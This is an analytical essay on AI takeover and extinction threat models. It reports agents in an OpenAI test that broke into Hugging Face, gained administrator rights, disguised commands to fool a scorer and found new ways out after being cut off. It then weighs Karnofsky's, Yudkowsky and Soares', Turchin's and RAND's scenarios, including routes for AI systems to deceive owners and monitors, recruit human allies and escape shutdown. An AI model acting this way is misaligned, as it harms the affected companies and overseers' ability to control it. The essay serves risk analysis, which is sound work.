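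The network had not become easier to attack, so access cannot explain the improvement. However, the increase from three successes in April to six in May is less certain than it looks. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts were going to succeed, chance alone would put six or more of those successes in the second group almost one time in five. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the Mythos models is better evidence of improvement.

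Results on long attacks may also jump, because small improvements at each step compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model with probability p of getting through each step would finish with probability p³². Finishing 30% of the time would require a p of about 0.963, and finishing 60% of the time would require about 0.984, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. These values are only illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and a good agent can recover from some failures. But they suggest that a model can go from nearly harmless to dangerous on the same network without a dramatic gain in intelligence.

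The simulation measures what a model can do once it has a target and a way in, but it cannot show how often a model would attack a network nobody had told it to attack. Companies use similar results as measures of capability when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policies.

### Was connectivity the cause?

On one reading, the Hugging Face attack was a failure of ordinary computer security. OpenAI put thousands of agents in sandboxes but let them all use one service connected to the internet. People had left working logins in public. The agents' base was an application that belonged to another cloud company's customer and required no login. OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommends established remedies such as giving each program only the permissions it needs, separating networks, and never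 relying on a single barrier.

The effect of the safeguards that OpenAI had left out also fits this reading. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it calls some of these experiments preliminary. The monitoring estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had since improved the system's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. Even if the real factor were 10, changing the instructions and surrounding software would have prevented most of the harm without making the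 model less intelligent.

On the other reading, the agents' abilities mattered as well as their access. If OpenAI had given an ordinary installation script the same access, the script would have fetched its packages through the service and stopped. It would not have noticed that other programs were leaving traces there, searched the internet for logins, or found a second way out after engineers had closed the first. A worm could have used one of the weaknesses if somebody had discovered it and written the code, but here the agents discovered the weaknesses themselves. OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs "continuous human direction".

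Some of what looks like capability may be disposition. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size. Because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched, outsiders cannot tell which model was more likely to join. But a system that can break into a company is much less dangerous if it gives up when its task proves impossible than if it keeps looking for another way.

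Both readings are right about what the attack required. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a truly isolated sandbox, and less capable software in the same sandbox would not have tried. Since both access and capability were necessary, it is not very useful to ask which was the cause. They were also not independent in this incident, because the agents used their capability to gain more access. OpenAI's agents began with a narrow link and turned it into administrator rights at another company by combining small openings that engineers had considered separately or did not know about. A worm, by contrast, can only enter machines that already have the weakness it exploits. People can therefore safely leave less access open to an agent as it becomes more capable.

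This complicates a threat model based only on infrastructure, because a map of a system's connections may be out of date within days. It also gives little support to the view that only superintelligence is dangerous. The agents worked at roughly the level of skilled human hackers, with far more patience and copies, and they spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist.

### Why this was not a takeover

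The agents held administrator rights on parts of Hugging Face's systems for a weekend, but they made no decisions for the company. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. An agent proposed a change to one private code repository, but the change never became part of the working software. The effects were stolen data, extensive repair work and a serious loss of confidence, all of which count as disruption.

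The agents also could not keep running without people. They ran on OpenAI's computers, within budgets OpenAI had set, and the agents leading the attack all stopped at once when their runs ended. OpenAI could shut down the rest without interrupting service to customers, because the agents were running only as part of a test. In that respect they were easier to stop than NotPetya, which was running on thousands of machines belonging to other people.

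The agents disguised commands in at least 96 of the transcripts. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents were always trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and the disguised commands they found were small trials. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent that set out to keep power would have to hide from the people who could switch it off, but these agents mostly wrote down their plans where those people could read them.

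People regained control, but they were slow and partly lucky. Hugging Face found an attack that OpenAI had missed, and the main coordinators had stopped before either company acted against them. After the agents lost access to Hugging Face, they stayed active on OpenAI's own network until 19 July and gained administrator control of a research cluster there. On the last day, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package service. Shutting down one group of agents is therefore not enough if another group can find its tools and stolen keys.

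OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get". That depends on how quickly later models learn to hide their actions, which the investigators could not measure. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. An attack would have been much harder to end if the agents had hidden their reasoning or run on computers that the owners depended on too heavily to turn off.

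## Human-level AI in very large numbers: Karnofsky's scenario and its critics

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered in the hundreds. Four years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, had imagined a far larger population. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat everyone on Earth if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain.

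Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems would attack. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building systems that can plan and do research as well as humans, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. Then he asks whether they would win. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A company trains a system that can do any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer.
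2. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so the company can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies do well-paid work such as programming and trading, and the income pays for more hardware. They also find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their number could reach billions.
4. Companies and governments use them throughout the economy, perhaps to operate robots and weapons.
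5. The copies mostly behave well until they see a good chance of winning, and then act together.

He accepts that a superintelligence might invent overpowering weapons, but he thinks the danger doesn't depend on it.

The copies would have no bodies, but Karnofsky answers that they could recruit human allies, operate military equipment remotely, and earn money to pay for whatever else they needed. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks software is harmless, but it leaves out the important difference that the AI systems would be running in buildings on Earth, where people could cut off their electricity.

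Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single one can dominate. Karnofsky finds this a reasonable answer to many fears about new military technology. But it fails if the AI systems side with each other against people, because the danger then depends on their total number and resources. Similarly, two countries with equal mercenary armies may be safe from each other but would still be in danger if both armies mutinied together.

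### Where the "several hundred million" comes from

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, later one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. She had estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparing computers with the human brain. The number of copies is

N = C / (r × T)

where

- N is the number of copies that can run for a year;
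- C is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training;
- r is the number of operations per second that one copy needs;
- T is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.16 × 10⁷.

Karnofsky sets C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴. Dividing C by r gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time for a single copy, or about 317 million years. The same computing power could run about 317 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at five billion, and over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces.

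Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2,000 times less. With that figure, the formula gives about 160,000 copies, roughly the workforce of one large technology company.

Karnofsky's huge population depends on his assumption that human-level AI will take an enormous amount of computing power to train. If a company could create it with a training run the size of those in 2025, human-level AI would arrive sooner but in much smaller numbers. Growing from 160,000 copies to 317 million takes about 11 doublings. If the number doubled every six months, that would take about five and a half years, during which people might notice that something was wrong.

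The compute needed to run each copy, r, is just as uncertain. Karnofsky's value is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. The table gives the number of copies if the true value is ten times lower or higher.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies after a 10³⁰ training run | Copies after a 5 × 10²⁶ training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 160,000 |
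| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 16,000 |

The formula also leaves out several practical matters. A copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 160,000 copies might do the work of 700,000 people. If the training run took only three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once, though for only a quarter of the time. But chips rarely reach full speed when running existing models, and a company that has spent its whole budget on training may need more money before it can run anything. Karnofsky's defenders reply that investors would quickly provide the money once they saw what the system could do, which seems likely.

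Most importantly, the formula gives the number of copies but doesn't show that any of them is as capable as a person. Two thousand times more computing power would help with a takeover only if the AI running on it could plan one.

### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Anthropic already had around 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to company figures published in September and reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. That is about a fifth of the lower estimate of 160,000, and it excludes the company's other platforms and everything its customers run.

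These agents are not yet the human-level workers in Karnofsky's scenario. Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research and development, where "leading" means they could finish most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. They did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

The supervision of the agents may matter more than their number. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people receive about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Thirty thousand agents produce far more than the staff could read, so the company must rely on software to choose what people see. This arrangement probably catches most ordinary misbehaviour, but it would be much less reliable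 in Karnofsky's scenario, where the AI systems that help people with security may be working with the AI systems they are supposed to watch.

### Ordinary weapons and a superhuman strategist

Some writers keep superintelligence but remove the futuristic technology. Stories about AI takeover often involve microscopic machines or other inventions that nobody knows how to make. A less exotic version uses only drones, robots, cyberattacks and biological weapons, all of which either exist or would be modest improvements on what does. It might unfold like this:

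1. An AI company relies on an AI adviser that its staff do not fully understand. The adviser gives the company a steady lead, which is a good reason to keep it secret.
2. The adviser breaks into rival companies and secretly replaces their best systems with copies loyal to itself. People go on believing that the systems are independent.
3. Companies that switch off their advisers fall behind, so most leave them on. The advisers help to build robots, and competing countries adopt these in their factories and armies.
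4. The advisers control the information that human experts use to check on them, and supply false reports until the robots can run the economy.
5. They then attack with the weapons that people have already built.

The process could take 20 years. Defenders of the scenario think automating the economy would be harder than the final attack, because machines that killed their human workers too early would be left with factories they could not run.

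This removes one reason for scepticism, since the scenario doesn't require a miraculous weapon. But it does require a strategist much more intelligent than any person, because the strategist has to manage rival governments for years without any of them discovering that its adviser works for somebody else. Supporters cite the false readings Stuxnet produced at Natanz, but those deceived the staff of one plant about a few measurements. Deceiving the experts of several countries about nearly everything would be a far larger task.

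### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think that intelligence beyond the human level is the decisive danger. In their 2025 book, they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such systems would rearrange the world for their own purposes and people would die "as a side effect".

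Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, according to an encyclopedia article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves without being as good at chess, but can safely predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident of the outcome for the same reason, even though they don't know how it would come about. But the comparison assumes a fair starting position. Even a very strong chess program loses to a competent player if it starts with too few pieces, and a new AI would begin with no army, land or power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to acquire what it lacks, but a reviewer for Lawfare lists whether it would succeed among the questions the book leaves open.

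The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, a single mind that thinks across hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The video channel AI in Context retells the story with many separate copies of Sable, a change it describes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss their choice of a single AI on the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*. They think there is probably a boundary between today's AI and systems that can develop their own technologies, like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

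They illustrate this with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons shrink to about 130 after 100 generations. If each produces 1.02, they grow to about 7,200, and the reaction keeps accelerating. A small difference between two AI systems could likewise have a very large effect if it determined whether one of them could keep improving itself. The analogy shows that such a threshold is possible, but not whether AI has one or where it would be.

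But Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on a sudden jump. *Why did you pick this setup?* includes an alternative close to Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy until, on an ordinary day, coordinated systems become able to push humanity aside. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it makes little difference whether one AI or a group carries out the plan.

The remaining disagreement is about whether numbers can substitute for superior intelligence. Karnofsky thinks that hundreds of millions of human-level workers would be enough. The version with ordinary weapons assumes a superhuman planner, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but requires less new technology than their scenario. Karnofsky's scenario also requires less, because human-level copies could use robots and weapons that people had already built. None of the three scenarios works with ordinary automation.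 Copying a program multiplies only the abilities it already has, so three hundred million copies of Slammer, which cannot plan, would still do nothing except send probes.

### Whether more minds mean faster progress

Karnofsky expects a large population of AI researchers to speed up technological progress, including progress in the technology for running more AI researchers. Critics of takeover stories doubt that the number of researchers is what limits research. Scientists publish more than 100 times as many papers a year as they did 70 years ago, but a matching acceleration in science or the economy is hard to find. Experiments take time, and so does building the equipment for them. An AI learned the board game Go in a day by playing against itself millions of times, but a scientist cannot learn about a new disease that way.

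Evidence from AI research partly supports Karnofsky. In November 2026, METR, where Cotra works, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the review found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and says METR thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders cannot check it.

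Critics can also cite this result. Anthropic was running far more agents than it had researchers, but the pace only roughly doubled. Either an agent still contributes much less than a researcher, or each additional researcher contributes less than the last. Software is also the easiest case for Karnofsky, because an AI can write and test a program entirely on a computer.

Weapons are a harder case. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. Defenders of the takeover scenarios reply that an expert who already knows how to build something works much faster than a beginner, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might need fewer experiments. That could save years on some projects, but the argument assumes superintelligence. A population of human-level systems would have to rely on working in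 parallel, and many of the steps in building a factory have to happen one after another.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky simply assumes that the AI systems would coordinate. He thinks communication would be easy, since they could open email accounts and write to each other, but being able to communicate does not give them a reason to cooperate. Different companies would train them for different purposes. If each system pursued its own goal single-mindedly, even a small difference between goals might set them against one another, and people could take advantage of the conflict.

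Karnofsky replies that companies build their systems in similar ways, so the systems may have more in common with each other than with people. He considers this at least reasonably likely but does not claim that the answer is clear. Wars between human countries have occasionally benefited wild animals without putting them in charge, and a war among powerful AI systems might likewise not help people much.

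The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence on this point, because agents running two different models cooperated. But they were all taking the same kind of test, and OpenAI had trained most of them to collaborate. It is a much bigger step for an accounting system at one company and a military drone at another to risk everything on a joint revolt.

A plan also becomes harder to keep secret as more copies know of it. Suppose 300 million copies know of a plan and each has a one in 100 million chance of revealing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that no copy reveals it is about e⁻³, or 5%. Real copies share the same training, so their chances are not independent, and they might all keep quiet or all be willing to talk. People might also ignore a warning, as OpenAI ignored several. Still, people would have many chances to discover a conspiracy among hundreds of millions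 of systems.

### Whether people could stop them

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. Discontented people mostly avoid attacking their government when they have no hope of winning, so a lack of fighting is weak evidence that they are content. The comparison is less convincing as a guide to how humans would respond. In a civil war, people disagree about which side should win, whereas almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to help stop it. They might not cooperate in time, though, given how slowly governments have acted together on other global problems.

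Switching off the servers is the obvious defence, and Karnofsky spends a long appendix on how AI systems might survive it. They would need a headquarters, by which he means property where they could safely run computers and build equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- Human allies could rent the property and servers in their own names. The AI systems might win these allies with money, threats, or a promise of good treatment after the takeover.
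- AI systems could deceive the company that owns them, so that its computers appeared to be doing profitable work while they did something else.
- A government could offer protection in return for help, or the systems could defend some territory with drones that they already operated.

A headquarters with enough weapons and allies might then deter an attack, as many small countries do. Karnofsky argues that restricting human-level AI to a few computers would not necessarily solve the problem. Anybody could still rent many other computers, so one system that escaped could make money, rent more of them, and multiply.

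Critics think this makes recruiting people look too easy. Successful leaders have usually relied on personal presence and a record of achievement as well as intelligence, and an AI that hired a human front man would depend on that person's loyalty. Governments can also freeze bank accounts and blockade territory. Defenders reply that many people have ruled through a figurehead, and that companies train language models on a vast amount of human writing and conversation, which prepares them well to persuade people. Both sides have a point, but the objection is stronger against Karnofsky's scenario than against one with a superhuman strategist. People with human-level abilities try to seize power fairly often and mostly fail, so Karnofsky's AI copies would need their large numbers to do better.

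Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about defence. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they suggest that laboratories could check every order for synthetic DNA and that a great effort could make the internet more secure, but they expect even a massive effort of this kind to make little difference against an AI smarter than people. The same measures could still be very useful against Karnofsky's human-level systems, which would have to find weaknesses that human-level defenders had missed. Defenders could also run copies of these systems if they could trust them.

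### Chips and electricity

A population of copies also needs space for its chips and electricity to run them. A typical data-centre chip of the mid-2020s can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. By Karnofsky's figures, one chip could run ten copies, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips. If each chip used one kilowatt, including cooling, the total would be 32 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce that total, and the inefficiencies of real data centres would increase it.

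This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's suggestion that a huge population could hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. A force of 160,000 copies would be much easier to hide. It would need 16,000 chips and 16 megawatts of power, so it could fit in one data centre and look like an ordinary business. At least until hardware improved a great deal, the AI systems could stay hidden only if their numbers were relatively small.

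Karnofsky's best reply is that the AIs would not have to hide, because people would build the data centres and want them to keep running. In his scenario, the AI copies do useful work for years before they turn on anyone, and by then their owners may find it very expensive to switch them off. This makes resistance less likely, but people would still supply the electricity and replace the chips. Unless robots could do that work, the AIs would still depend on millions of human workers after defeating humanity.

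## What extinction would require: the RAND study and the problem of maintenance

If machines killed everyone, they would also kill the workers who maintain them. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what an AI would need to kill every human.

### The search for a counterexample

Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on hijacked robots, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The three researchers then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to wipe out the species. They considered whether an AI could succeed, not whether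 it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one does not confirm it, since three researchers looking at three threats may have missed something. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", any serious doubt about a scenario is also enough to keep that scenario from refuting it. The study is therefore more useful for identifying obstacles to extinction than for estimating how likely extinction is.

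Vermeer distrusts attempts to estimate that likelihood. He calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In the same article, Nate Soares says the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Vermeer and Khlaaf's complaint is fair against precise percentages, but it applies equally to confident reassurance. Some of the assumptions are also easier to test than Vermeer suggests. Engineers can find out how often robots break down and how long a power station runs unstaffed.

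### Nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The study considered an AI that a government had put into the chain of command, one that deceived the people in charge, and one that seized control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found no plausible way for any of these AIs to cause extinction.

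Disease came closer to being a plausible cause of extinction. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare no more than one person in about 1.6 million. Some communities would also isolate themselves, and an attacker would have to reach them separately. The team could not determine whether extinction by disease was likely, but could not rule it out.

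The team found that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" in a passage that The Sociable quotes. They add that it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

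The study is therefore less reassuring than the headlines about it. It found one way to kill everyone and another that it could not rule out, and it notes that several disasters together might cause extinction even if none could alone. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The study is much more reassuring about accidents, because none of its extinction scenarios could happen unless someone or something was trying to cause it.

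### Whether ordinary automation could meet the four requirements

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
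4. the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

A programmer can give ordinary automation an aim in a limited sense, as the designers of the Soviet Perimeter system did when they specified the conditions for a launch. But extinction would require follow-up actions against survivors, and a program with a fixed list of actions could not deal with a community its programmer had not thought of.

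The aim probably does not have to be extinction itself, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint, argues that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm. An AI that aims to turn everything into paperclips might pursue the last survivors as persistently as one that aims to kill everyone. RAND's requirement seems right if it means any aim that leaves no room for people, but too narrow if it means only the aim of exterminating them. The preprint offers no evidence that an AI with such an aim is likely, and it does not estimate the probability of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki call it a failure-mode analysis, but it is purely conceptual and lacks the scoring that engineers use in such analyses.

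Control of physical systems is the requirement that ordinary automation comes closest to meeting, because people have already put computers in charge of turbines, chemical plants and, as the nuclear false alarms showed, warning systems. But controlling existing equipment would not be enough for the scenario that RAND found most threatening. No existing industry makes the necessary gases in sufficient quantities, so somebody would have to plan, finance and build one.

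**Persuasion and deception.** Stuxnet deceived the staff at Natanz by replaying 21 seconds of recorded readings, so a simple program can hide one particular thing from people who are not expecting it. Replaying recordings would not be enough to hide a new chemical industry from international monitors, who would ask questions, compare the answers with shipping records, and expect an explanation for any discrepancy.

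An AI that can hold a conversation might do much better. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, tells Scripps News that he can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist into making something dangerous, because researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that laboratory work fails if one step or condition is wrong. Xing's point doesn't rule out Larsen's scenario, but it makes it harder, because the AI would have to keep deceiving the scientist through a long series of failures.

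**Survival without people.** Neither ordinary automation nor AI meets this requirement today. It is also what most clearly separates extinction from takeover, because an AI that ruled over people could make them do the maintenance.

### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to human survival, published a reply to RAND in June 2025, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that the study measured the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people by the Observatory's figure, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, the reply argues, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

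A reader objected in the comments that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. That is a reasonable defence of the study, but the Observatory's point holds for takeover, since the difficulty of killing the last survivors would not stop a machine that only needs people to obey.

The Dutch example itself needs some correction. The Rotterdam figure leaves out the five days of fighting before the surrender, in which more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. Including them still leaves the total well below 0.1% of the population, so the arithmetic survives. The circumstances matter more:

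- **The threat was credible.** German troops had already entered the country, and their commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. An AI that had done all the damage it could with one cyberattack would have nothing comparable to threaten.
- **Somebody could surrender.** The Dutch commander-in-chief gave an order and nearly all his troops obeyed it. No one could do this for the whole world, so an AI might have to force or persuade many governments separately.
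- **Most people expected to live.** For the country's Jews this expectation was terribly wrong, because the occupiers and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of them. This supports the Observatory's claim that killing becomes easier after a surrender. But people who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have little reason to give in.
- **Outsiders reversed it.** Allied armies liberated the Netherlands in 1944 and 1945. An AI that had taken over one country would face the same danger, while one that had taken over every country would not.

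So the example applies to an AI that has forces, can repeat its threats and can bargain, but not to ordinary automation, which could destroy a city and still be unable to accept or use a surrender. The Observatory also suggests that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs until they did not resist, or hire them with stolen money. Both methods need skill at persuasion, and neither removes the need for maintenance.

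The German occupiers met that need by leaving most of the work to the Dutch. Civil servants, police and railway staff mostly stayed in their jobs, so a fairly small German administration could run the country.

### Power, chips and repairs

Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, describes the alternative to human labour as a self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Self-sufficiency depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI clever enough to run a power station through robots would not be self-sufficient if the station still employed people and had no robots.

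Nobody has tried to run an industrial society without people, so the times in this table are rough.

| What the machines need | What would go wrong without people | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power at a data centre | The generators run out of diesel | One to three days |
| The electricity grid | Faults go unrepaired and fuel deliveries stop | Hours to a few weeks |
| Separate solar power | Batteries and power electronics wear out, then the panels | 10 to 15 years, and 25 to 30 for the panels |
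| Existing chips | Chips, cooling equipment and power supplies fail | Years, in falling numbers |
| Mobile robots | Motors, joints and batteries wear out | Days to a few years, depending on the robot |
| New chips | Factories lose their staff and deliveries | Production stops almost at once |

The power grid would probably be the first serious problem. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and when they differ too much, automatic protection disconnects power stations to save them from damage. In April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and engineers needed most of a day to restore them. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 ended when staff travelled to the substations. Without people or capable robots, a blackout like either one might be permanent.

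The RAND study notes that in its disease scenario, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The survivors would then only have to outlast the machines hunting them, which might mean hiding for a few weeks.

An AI that planned ahead could avoid depending on the grid. The data centre for 160,000 copies in Karnofsky's scenario would need about 16 megawatts. Solar panels average perhaps a fifth of their maximum output over the year, so the data centre would need about 80 megawatts of panels, or 200,000 panels of 400 watts each. It would also need more than 200 megawatt-hours of batteries for a 14-hour night, and more for cloudy weeks. People already build solar farms of this size. Such a site could run for years with modest repairs, though robots would have to make the repairs.

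The chips might also last a while. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced more than half of them to faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about a tenth of the chips would have failed every year, and half would have been left after six or seven years. The true rate of permanent failure is presumably lower, because restarting a chip often fixes the fault. The machines could also take chips from other data centres. This would give them time to learn to make new chips, which they would still need eventually.

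Making new chips is far harder than keeping old ones running. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain, and the two disagree about how serious a setback this would be for AI. Lee says the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of employees in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. The makers of Stuxnet faced the same difficulty on a small scale when they needed the unwritten knowledge of Iranian engineers.

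Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the factories would be very profitable, and that a generally capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Another reply is that machines with plenty of time could make chips by older, slower methods that companies now reject because they cost too much. These replies are plausible for an AI that learns new physical tasks quickly. They don't show that ordinary automation could run a chip factory without people, because these factories are already heavily automated and still need people, largely to handle the faults that the automation cannot.

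### Robots without nanotechnology

The best-known extinction stories avoid the maintenance problem with nanotechnology, microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, explains why these stories rely on it in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Such machines would be hidden and quick to build, could strike everywhere at once, would need no people, and could give the first AI a huge advantage in computing power. But many people doubt that either nanotechnology or superintelligence is possible, and a story that needs both seems even less likely.

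So Turchin imagines a world where neither can exist and asks whether AI could still kill everyone. He answers with a three-stage scenario. First, an AI takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser of a human leader. It then builds an economy there that robots can run, including humanoid robots to operate machinery designed for people. Finally, it attacks everybody else.

Turchin distinguishes three outcomes that other writers often treat as one. An AI could kill everyone and itself without robots. It could also rule the world without robots by making people work for it. It would need robots that could maintain themselves only if its goal was to keep ruling a world without people. This is a useful correction to RAND's fourth requirement, which is strictly necessary only if the machines still have to find survivors or have a goal that requires them to keep running after the attack.

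His middle stage is the weak point. Turchin thinks building the robots might take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. He also thinks the robot economy would have to become comparable in size to the world economy, and he admits that hiding it could be hard. A year is very little time for growth on that scale, given how long people take to build a single chip factory. The longer the buildup takes, the more likely another country is to notice and bomb the factories, or a rival AI is to take power somewhere else.

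Turchin's argument shows that nanotechnology is not essential. His scenario does not require superintelligence either, but it still needs an AI advanced enough to secretly govern a country, design an economy and fight a war.

### What robots could do in 2026

According to Cotra, factories were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year by 2026, though she agrees that the robots were not very useful yet. She thinks the main limit is the software controlling them, which is improving fast. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

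Lee puts even more weight on reliability. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out is not worth buying. The same problem decides whether a population of robots could maintain itself. Suppose that

- L is the average number of days a robot works between breakdowns;
- h is the number of days of robot labour that each breakdown costs, including the labour of making the replacement part.

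Repairs then take up a fraction h/L of all the robots' working time. If h is greater than L, robots break down faster than they can be repaired, and the number of working robots shrinks. If each robot broke down every week and each repair took ten days of labour, the robots would fall further behind each day. If each broke down once a year, the same repairs would take less than 3% of their time. So longer-lasting motors and joints could matter as much as better AI.

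The number of robots needed is a smaller obstacle than it seems if production grows quickly. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year after that. In ten years they would have made about ten million. Even if each robot lasted only two years, more than seven million would still be working, because most would have been built in the previous two years. But if the factories then stopped, no robots would be working two years later.

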